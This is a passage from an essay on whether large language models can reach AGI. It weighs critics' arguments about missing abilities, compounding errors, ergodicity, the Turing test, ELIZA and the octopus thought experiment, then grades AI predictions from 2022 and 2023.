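The lesson's point about rare situations has held up better. Bergstrom and West quote the writer Ted Chiang on self-driving cars that crash into an overturned truck because such trucks are scarce in the training data, while a person driving for the first time knows to stop. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. One experiment measures this gap by having AI managers run a real café, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The critics' view that language models will stop short of AGI would gain support if new models kept scoring higher on exams but still ran the café badly, and would lose support if they ran it better too.

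A method that falls short of AGI can still be a useful step towards it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares language models to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not put civilisation on a dead-end track. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn in a different way. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles, thinks the focus on language models has delayed AGI. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports his remark that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". If he is right, language models have drawn money and talent away from more promising approaches.

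Anyone who treats ChatGPT's success as a guarantee of AGI commits the first-step fallacy. But pointing out the fallacy doesn't by itself give any reason to think that language models will stop short of AGI. To argue that, a critic has to identify something the models lack that further development of the same kind won't supply.

### What critics say is missing

Gary Marcus thinks AGI is achievable, but that language models won't achieve it. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) argues that invented facts and unreliable reasoning are inherent in the technology. His main evidence is that he listed these faults within a month of ChatGPT's release and, three years later, still found them in every model from every large developer. He expects trustworthy AGI to come from systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit machinery for reasoning and planning,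 in which a language model is at most one component.

The pattern is real, but Marcus is extrapolating, just as the optimists are. He infers that future models will have the faults of past ones, and his inference is as weak as theirs if nobody can say exactly why the faults must persist. He also looks at whether a fault occurs, but users care about how often it does. Every generation of airliners has had crashes, yet flying has become very safe. Marcus grants that language models have improved a great deal in quantity but denies that they have improved in kind. That distinction is hard to maintain for reliability, which is a matter of degree. The mathematical results of October 2026 also make it hard to say that the models can't reason. He can still argue that they reason well in fields where someone can check the answer and less predictably elsewhere.

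Ben Goertzel, who has organised yearly conferences on AGI since 2006, argues in *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* (2023) that invented facts are only a symptom of deeper limits. He writes that a perfect fact-checker would make ChatGPT far more useful but hardly closer to AGI, because it would still be rearranging pieces of human knowledge and would form no new knowledge from experience. On his account, the model has no coherent inner picture of the world its words refer to, and it is bad at abstraction. When a friend of his asked ChatGPT how to manage a project to create a new universe, it recommended a clear plan, a budget and regular meetings. Goertzel points out that it would have given the same generic advice to someone opening a hardware store.

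Goertzel's best evidence on abstraction comes from letter puzzles that Mitchell had tried on GPT-3. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? A solver has to see that each string is a run of the alphabet, that the last letter moves forward by one, and that nothing comes after *z*, so *xya* is an elegant answer and *xyd* is an unimaginative but reasonable one. GPT-3 answered *xye*, which fits no obvious rule. Goertzel concluded that the network was blending similar examples from its training text and could not think.

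In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that such puzzles are unfair to a program that receives text as tokens and may never process individual letters. The reader had tried the same puzzle on ChatGPT with each letter in its own quotation marks. It first gave the senseless answer "Z". Told that this was wrong, it replied that no letter follows Z, so the pattern breaks down. When the reader pressed it for a letter anyway, it gave the elegant answer "A". Both a single failure and a success after two hints are therefore weak evidence about whether a system has a given ability.

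The clearest gap is learning after training. Marcus quotes the engineer Mike Brock, who describes GPT-4 as a network that developers train on past data and then lock in place. A new employee is of little use in the first week but valuable after six months. A chatbot can keep notes and reread them in its prompt, but its parameters don't change over six months of work.

Developers have tried to keep training the model on each day's work, but the same parameters store everything the network has learned, so an adjustment that adds one skill can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zhang reports that Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, has seen it begin after a few hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters less, so it preserves more of the old abilities but adds little new knowledge. So far, developers work around the problem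 by replacing the model often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tests a new version of its model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. O'Neill, Millidge and Schulman expect the interval between major new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point users would hardly notice that the model itself never learns as it works.

This gap is clearest in robots, according to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). A person with very little practice can do useful work with an existing robot by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough. Yet developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes, when a machine that learned as people do would need only a few tries.

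How reassuring this is depends on how hard the missing parts are to add, and experts disagree widely about that. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists six problems, including planning at several levels, learning from video and learning from little data, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, since the list includes reliability, where even Marcus sees some improvement. At the other extreme, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital in the interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025) that the necessary discoveries already exist and that there is no wall ahead.

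Goertzel thought language models could serve as one lobe of an artificial mind but never as its core, yet in the same essay he suspected that human-level AGI was quite close. People on both sides tend to overlook this combination of views. Marcus counts language models' use of calculators and Python interpreters against them, since a complete solution would not need such tools. But the use of these tools also shows that engineers can add parts fairly easily. Marcus could therefore be right about language models even if AGI arrived as soon as the people whom ChatGPT frightened fear, for example if a language model with a memory, a planner and some tools reached it in 2029.

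Schulman's own remarks from September 2026 are consistent with some abilities lagging behind others. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked him and two others what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI, use it for a while, and then find that "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He said work stalls where the model's judgement is weak or it can't check itself well enough, and he thought the cycle might repeat more often than people expect. He was answering a hypothetical question, and he didn't say that chat models can never lead to AGI. In the same conversation, by Zhang's account, he expected AI to overtake the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer within three to four years.

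### Compounding errors and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist when ChatGPT appeared, thinks the method behind language models is wrong and doubts that adding parts to them can fix it. He has often argued this with a short calculation. Suppose that each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that there is no way back. An answer of n tokens then has a probability of (1 − e)^n of being acceptable. If e is 1%, the probability for an answer of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. For an answer of a page or two, the probability is close to zero.

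| Chance of a fatal error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On these assumptions, better training only postpones the failure. A model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much before it is equally likely to have failed. A year of unsupervised work would require an error rate that no training run could plausibly reach.

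The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and permanent. None of these assumptions fits real writing well. Most tokens in a paragraph could be different without harm. If only five of the hundred affect the substance, the chance of getting all five right, with a 1% error rate on each, is 95%. The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. If the model rereads its work and repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of a sound paragraph rises from 37% to 90%.

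Whether models correct their errors depends partly on how developers train them. A model that only learns to predict the next word of human text always continues from what a person wrote during training, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Patel describes this kind of imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. In the reinforcement learning that developers have since added, the model writes a whole solution and the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so training reinforces the habit of noticing and correcting mistakes. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 write out long stretches of working before they answer. They became much better at difficult problems, although LeCun's formula implies that the extra length should have made them worse.

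The most extreme example of error correction comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, and that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A claim this large needs better confirmation than a newsletter. But even at an average of one uncorrected error per million lines, a proof of that length would be correct only about once in 36 million attempts. Proofs anywhere near this long are possible only because the checker rejects bad steps and the author tries again.

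LeCun could fairly answer that in such cases the checker catches many of the errors. Nobody has a checker for a business plan, a diagnosis or a difficult conversation with an employee, so the model has to catch its own errors, which Schulman named as one of the weaknesses of these models. The compounding argument therefore doesn't prove that long answers must go wrong, but it is a reason to expect trouble in long tasks without clear feedback. The messy café example is relevant to those tasks too.

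LeCun also argues that text leaves out knowledge that children and cats gain without reading, such as how objects fall, roll and block one another. He thinks a system that only continues text will never get this knowledge from books. He wants machines to acquire a world model in a similar way, by watching video and acting, so that they can predict the consequences of an action in outline and choose among plans by comparing the predicted results. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because a billion years of evolved perception and movement support it. Marcus describes how his three-year-old daughter worked out in a café that she could leave her chair backwards, through the gap between the seat and the back. She had never seen anyone do it, and she got it right without trial and error.

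One reply is that AGI, as most people now use the term, doesn't require physical skill. A system without it might still do accounting, legal research and programming. Text also contains a good deal of information about physics, such as what happens to ice cubes in a hot pan. How much models can learn about the physical world from text is an empirical question, and OpenAI has bet on language models. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman explains why the company gave up video generation to concentrate on them. He considers the debate about text models settled and says the technology "is going to go to AGI". In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he puts himself "70 to 80% there", while conceding that the models remain very uneven.

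Brockman's company needs investors to believe this, so his confidence is weak evidence. LeCun has no such stake in OpenAI's success, but he had spent years on the rival approach before ChatGPT appeared. Criticism from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is less expected. His influential essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with more computation beat human ingenuity, and many people read it as a case for scaling language models. According to R&D World, Sutton has since publicly sided with Marcus on their limitations. He doubts how language models learn but still believes in the power of computation, so his view doesn't support the claim that machines in general will fall short.

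### Ergodicity and the claim that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do think that machines in general will fall short. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible, by any method and at any date. They are strict materialists, so nothing in the argument depends on a soul. It goes roughly like this:

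1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Intelligent behaviour requires the working of the entire system, so a partial model won't reproduce it.
5. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

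Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its behaviour with the context and has no fixed space of possible states. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can write down equations for how it behaves. The formal core of the problem, they argue, is that complex systems lack a property called ergodicity.

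A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many runs at a single moment. Dice are an easy example. One person who rolls a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll once each. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters for which this fails. In each round a fair coin decides whether the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the gamble seems to pay 5% a round. Here are the four equally likely results for a player who starts with $100 and plays twice:

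| First round | Second round | Final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $225 |
| × 1.5 | × 0.6 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 1.5 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 0.6 | $36 |

The average is $110.25, as expected, but three players in four have lost money. A win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the average player has about $13,000 and the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average. Knowing the average over all players is therefore almost no help in predicting what will happen to one of them.

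Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on a sample of past cases. That average is a good guide to future error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life they never do, because people, their intentions and their circumstances keep changing, and a conversation creates new contexts as it goes along. Low error in training therefore doesn't guarantee low error later. They make the same objection to the kind of approximation theorem that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite. Such a theorem concerns a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, but in a changing world, they argue, the function isn't fixed and the inputs aren't bounded.

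Landgrebe and Smith are right that nothing guarantees a model will work on cases unlike its training data, but it still might. A doctor who trained on last decade's patients has no guarantee of treating tomorrow's correctly either. Success depends on how much the new cases differ and how well the learner handles the difference, and both are matters of degree. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because models cope with prompts of a few sentences, almost all of which nobody has written before. They may mean that models fail when the underlying pattern is new. The solutions to open mathematical problems count against that too, although mathematics is unusually orderly.

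The gamble supports Landgrebe and Smith's argument less than it seems to, because it is non-ergodic and yet a simple program can model it perfectly. They anticipate this objection and reply that the simple case doesn't generalise, because real complex systems lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on that claimed lack of regularity, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't support the conclusion.

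The argument also uses "model" in two senses. In the first premise, the mathematical model that every program implements is just the program's own rules. The third premise says we can't have a model in the sense of an accurate mathematical description of a human brain, but a program doesn't have to contain one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anyone having modelled him. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. The brain presumably does this without an exact model of its surroundings or itself, so they need to explain why a computer, which is also a physical system, can't.

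They support the fourth premise by pointing out that even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs thought. This shows that brains need the disturbed parts, but not that everything that does a brain's work needs them. Petrol cars need spark plugs to run, for example, but electric cars don't.

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case against people who use simulation to argue that AGI is possible. Those people reason that the brain is a physical system, that a sufficiently powerful computer can simulate any physical system, and that a computer can therefore do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the second step is an unproven conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, a simulation needs a starting state, and nobody can measure the state of some 10^26 interacting particles in a living brain. This is a problem for anyone hoping to reach AGI by copying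 a brain atom by atom, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is trying to do that.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment. But a living person is also one trajectory and can't forecast an open environment. If a simulated accountant did the books as well as the original and was equally unable to predict next year's tax law, it would have matched human intelligence, which is all that AGI requires. To prove AGI impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nothing can perform people's cognitive tasks without modeling the whole human organism, and they do not show this.

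## Whether fluent conversation shows general intelligence

Much of the disagreement over the early chatbots is about how much a good conversation reveals about a speaker's other abilities. It reveals a lot about a person's. Someone who can explain a lease and answer awkward follow-up questions about it can probably also plan a journey and learn a new job, which is partly why employers hold interviews. This inference works because people develop both their conversation and their other abilities through years of living among objects and other people. It may not work for a language model, whose conversational ability comes from training on text.

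### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversational game to replace the question "Can machines think?" He started from a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer written questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, and an interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether a digital computer could play the man's part satisfactorily against a human opponent.

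*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) collects the passages in which Turing explains why he wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" He thought the question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and that settling the meaning of "think" by surveying how people use the word would be absurd. His imitation game also draws a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, so a machine doesn't lose just for not looking human.

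Turing predicted that by about 2000, a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since treated this prediction as a pass mark.

Turing also described a version of his test with no human opponent. He compared it to an oral examination, which an examiner uses to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His proposal is far more convincing if the interrogator behaves like an examiner. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and most people who tried ChatGPT in its first winter were having a friendly conversation.

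Rapaport thinks that whether people take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". That seems right if the worry is misplaced trust. But it doesn't help forecast AGI, because whether a system can do a lawyer's job doesn't depend on whether people think it is intelligent.

### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. ELIZA matches patterns in what the user types. Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", it finds the words "you" and "me" and puts whatever stands between them into a template, producing "What makes you think I hate you?" It would do the same if "hate" were "admire" or "photograph". If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The therapist was a shrewd choice because a therapist can answer nearly any remark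 with a question, without knowing anything about the subject.

Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with a mind because of the words it prints. Marcus, quoted in R&D World, accuses language models of "preying on the Eliza effect". *A test of artificial intelligence* quotes Mitchell as saying that "really dumb chatbots" met Turing's criterion decades ago.

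A user's feeling of being understood is very weak evidence of general intelligence, because a short list of rules like ELIZA's can produce it. That doesn't show that ChatGPT is just a larger ELIZA. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) usefully suggests looking at the behaviour that prompts people's reactions rather than the reactions themselves. ChatGPT can summarise a lease or repair a computer program, which ELIZA can't do.

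Chalmers cautions that a system's convincing description of consciousness is much weaker evidence that it is conscious if its training text was full of people describing consciousness. When someone put one of Lemoine's leading questions about LaMDA's sentience to GPT-3 with the word "not" added, several of GPT-3's replies were denials that it was sentient. The same caution applies to conversation as evidence of general intelligence. Chatbots are trained on human exchanges and on rankings of which answers people like, so we should expect coherent, pleasant replies from them whether or not they are capable of much else.

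### Form, meaning and the octopus

Some critics think that no amount of text could teach a model what words mean. The best-known argument for this is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between an expression, e, and a communicative intent, i, that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding is getting from e to i. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a listener to shut the window, an intent that concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given many examples of e but none of i, so they argue that it has nothing from which to learn how the two are paired.

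Their thought experiment goes like this:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately.
3. The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. As long as A chats about her day it gets away with this, because small talk only has to hang together.
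4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A is content because she supplies the meaning herself.
5. A bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help, and A would notice the deception if the bear gave her time.

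Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the idea its popular name. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together according to how often they went together in its training text, with no reference to what they mean. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

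The usual reply is that text carries a lot of information about the world. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models trained on text sometimes represent colour and space with the same structure as models trained on sensory data. For colour, this means roughly that the model places "red" near "orange" and far from "blue", as human colour vision does. But a model trained only on text could represent orange as lying between red and yellow and still be unable to pick out an orange object.

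Advice about the bear needs this relational knowledge. The octopus has to know that people can sharpen sticks, that a long spear keeps an animal further away than a short one, and that running from a bear is usually a mistake. All of this is in books, and the octopus doesn't have to recognise a stick to use it. The octopus in the story fails partly because it has overheard only two people's small talk. A language model trains on thousands of accounts of bears, and chatbots now give sensible answers to A's question.

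Bender and Koller anticipated this and denied that the quantity of text matters. They argue that people keep having new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that extracts general patterns doesn't need to memorise every reply, just as a child can learn to add without memorising every sum.

I think their paper runs together two claims.

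Under Bender and Koller's definition, a model trained only on text has no access to intents and so can't learn meaning. That may well be true, but most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. They also predict that such a model will eventually make mistakes with language that reveal its lack of understanding. This prediction bears on AGI, but it doesn't follow from their definition. Bender and Koller come close to granting this when they discuss translation programs trained on separate collections of text in two languages. If these programs became accurate, they write, the surprising conclusion would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. By the same reasoning, accurate legal work might not require it either, and people who fear competent machines would have just as much reason to fear them.

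The argument also applies to fewer systems than its popularity suggests. Bender and Koller limit it to models trained on form alone, such as a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Without ever seeing a program run, it would have no way to learn what the programs do. But they concede that unit tests in the code, which state what output a program should give for a certain input, could supply part of what is missing. Developers have since gone well beyond form alone, training models on images and on the results of running code the models wrote. Even ChatGPT's first version had learned from contractors' rankings of responses, which carry some information about what people wanted when they typed a request.

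### A modern Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the results of a three-party Turing test in 2025 and later published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an interrogator chats with a person and a program on a split screen, knowing that one of them is a program, and after five minutes has to say which is the person. In a separate replication, the conversations lasted 15 minutes. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some undergraduates at the university and the rest paid volunteers from an online platform.

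For some of the conversations, the researchers gave the language models a "persona" prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular human character and writing style. An interrogator who couldn't tell the program from the human would pick the program as the human half the time.

| Program | Persona prompt | How often interrogators took it for the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
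| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 clearly passed with the persona. Interrogators picked it as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the real person. They picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Both models would also have passed without a persona if the pass mark were Turing's 30%.

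The scores also show that the test doesn't measure general competence. In the lower half of the table, ELIZA, a set of rules from 1966, did about as well as GPT-4o, which could write working programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. A score of 22% could have come from either one. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, though a paragraph of instructions about character can't have made the model twice as intelligent.

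Bergen calls it "humanlikeness". He says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that displays of knowledge had little to do with it. A program that instantly answers a question about medieval land law reveals that it is a machine, so a very capable system can fail the test by knowing too much. The test result is therefore poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

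A model that passes the test has shown that it can keep up a character for a quarter of an hour, which involves keeping track of what both sides have written, responding to jokes and holding back most of what it could say. Jones describes the test as "a game about lying" and warns that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Fraudsters can exploit a model's ability to pass as human, however far off AGI may be.

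The effect of the persona also suggests a limit to the models' abilities. Bergen remarks that they can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A clever person trying to pass as someone else would begin by working out a character to play, but in this experiment the researchers worked out the character for the models.

The undergraduates were slightly better at spotting the machine than the online volunteers, possibly because they could ask about campus life. This fits Dennett's distinction, since a question about a local café is closer to probing than one about the weather. Even so, five minutes of questions from an ordinary interrogator is a fairly easy test.

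### Language and thought in the brain

Many people find it hard to believe that an unthinking machine could write well, because finding the right words feels like part of thinking. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has spent 15 years gathering evidence that the brain handles language separately from thinking. She has also helped apply that evidence to chatbots.

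In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and regularities of a language. A speaker who has it says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though "bedroom", the noun nearest the verb, is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done, and it draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, a grasp of the situation and social sense.

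On this view, optimists commit a fallacy if they assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. Critics commit the same fallacy if they take a chatbot's silly reasoning as proof that it hasn't mastered language, because "good at language implies good at thought" is logically equivalent to "bad at thought implies bad at language".

Brain scans show that a network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program, listen to music or think about what somebody else believes. People with global aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, have lost nearly all their language, but some can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

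Logic is the hardest kind of thought to separate from language. In MIT's *Separating logic and language*, Hope Kean points out that small propositions combine into larger thoughts much as words combine into sentences. Kean (2026) nevertheless found that the brain's language network was not engaged while healthy adults did logic tasks, and that patients with severe aphasia performed normally on them.

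These stroke patients show that thought can survive the loss of language, but they can't establish the suspicion about chatbots, that language can exist with little thought behind it. For this, Mahowald and colleagues rely on the models themselves. Asked to continue "The meaning of life is", GPT-2 produced a grammatical passage that made very little sense and ended in "people are just machines". In language models, the two abilities developed at different times. Formal competence appeared in models of about GPT-2's size and soon levelled off near human performance in English. Functional competence improved less consistently with scale, and developers turned to human feedback and outside tools to raise it.

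This gives the critics only limited support. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model can pick up non-linguistic abilities from text. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that even if language and thought use separate mechanisms in the adult brain, they may not develop separately in children. If language helps thought develop, learning language might also produce some ability to think.

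Agüera y Arcas replies more directly that language and thought are not separate in language models. The same network, with the same training, produces both grammar and arithmetic, so we may learn little about the network from a map of the human brain.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tested this on five models, using five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network (generally no more than 5%) that is enough to do the task. To check a circuit for verb agreement, for example, researchers can give the model "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". They then replace all activity outside the circuit with activity recorded when the model read "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", that preference comes from the circuit.

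Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as the brain research would suggest. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language network of the kind found in people. The two kinds of task did divide when the researchers tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, because formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Agüera y Arcas is therefore right that the brain's layout doesn't carry over neatly to the models, though "not separate" goes too far.

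Whether language and reasoning run on separate networks may not matter much for AGI. People reason well with separate networks, and a machine with a single network could reason well or badly. Someone would have to test its reasoning to find out.

### Tests on which fluency doesn't help

The dispute was still open in November 2026, when Antipov (2026) reported in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* that five scientists could not agree on what counts as intelligence. In that article, Bender said that coherent speech doesn't prove there are thoughts behind it. She had made the point more bluntly ("We're imagining a mind that isn't there") in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025).

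Mitchell objects mainly to how people measure intelligence. She told Stone that when a machine does something without what we would consider intelligence, "we change our definition". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do and how researchers could test it better. Benjamin Bergen accepts that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people, and concludes that the Turing test is no longer about brainpower.

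Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Leon Bergen, a linguist at the same university as Benjamin Bergen, also told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. If he is right, it is harder to extrapolate from that success.

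LeCun has proposed solving a new problem without prior training as a criterion for intelligence, and both sides could use it. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes his paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, which he borrowed: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

Such a test needs tasks that the system hasn't met in training, and scoring that gives no credit for a plausible explanation. In the ARC puzzles, for example, the solver sees a progression of pictures, has to work out the rule behind it and then predicts what comes next. Only a correct prediction earns credit. If conversation and general ability go together in language models, models that converse better should also do better on such puzzles without special practice. Otherwise, chatbots could keep getting better at conversation while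 their scores stayed near zero.

In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, a researcher objects that the ARC puzzles require a system to behave like a human, which isn't necessarily the same as being intelligent. A low score might then reflect an unfamiliar kind of mind. A high score is also ambiguous if developers have trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles. Test makers can guard against this by keeping the puzzles secret and changing the kind of puzzle as well as the examples. If a model's score drops sharply after a change of format that barely slows people down, its earlier success probably came from practice.

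## How the predictions of 2022 and 2023 have turned out

Few of the people who argued over ChatGPT in its first year said what would prove them wrong, or by when. No event can refute the pause letter's claim that nonhuman minds "might eventually" outsmart us, and Hinton's estimate of "20 years or less" runs until 2043. But some claims were specific enough to check. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that progress would be slow. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the terms. The enthusiasts' most checkable claim came in 2024, when Elon Musk forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the next year. The review *2025 in AI predictions* grades that forecast as mostly false.

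| Prediction | Who and when | Grade at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most one of a list of AI milestones will happen before 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Almost certainly failed |
| No language model will learn from text that an object moves with the table it stands on | LeCun, 2022 | Failed |
| Later models will go on inventing facts and reasoning unreliably | Marcus, 2022 | Met so far |
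| AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Musk, 2024 | Failed |
| AGI is still a few paradigm shifts away | Marcus and Davis, 2023 | Open |
| People will come to see the models of 2023 as the first AGI | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Open |

Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet at even odds. Its milestones included a training run on hardware worth $1 billion and a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, the exam collection on which Chinchilla averaged 67.5%. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the pair's chance of winning at 8%.

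LeCun's example came from an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If someone pushes a table, whatever stands on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text spells this out, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly the following year.

He was closer to the mark about physical skill. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano and completed 61 of its 100 attempts, reports Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. But none of the nine got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes between them. (Some of the trouble may lie in the controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control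 software took Astra from five successes in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model.)

### A change of puzzle

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC puzzles, released a version in a new format, and the best models scored close to zero on it. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, consists of rule-finding puzzles on coloured grids. Untrained people can solve its tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%.

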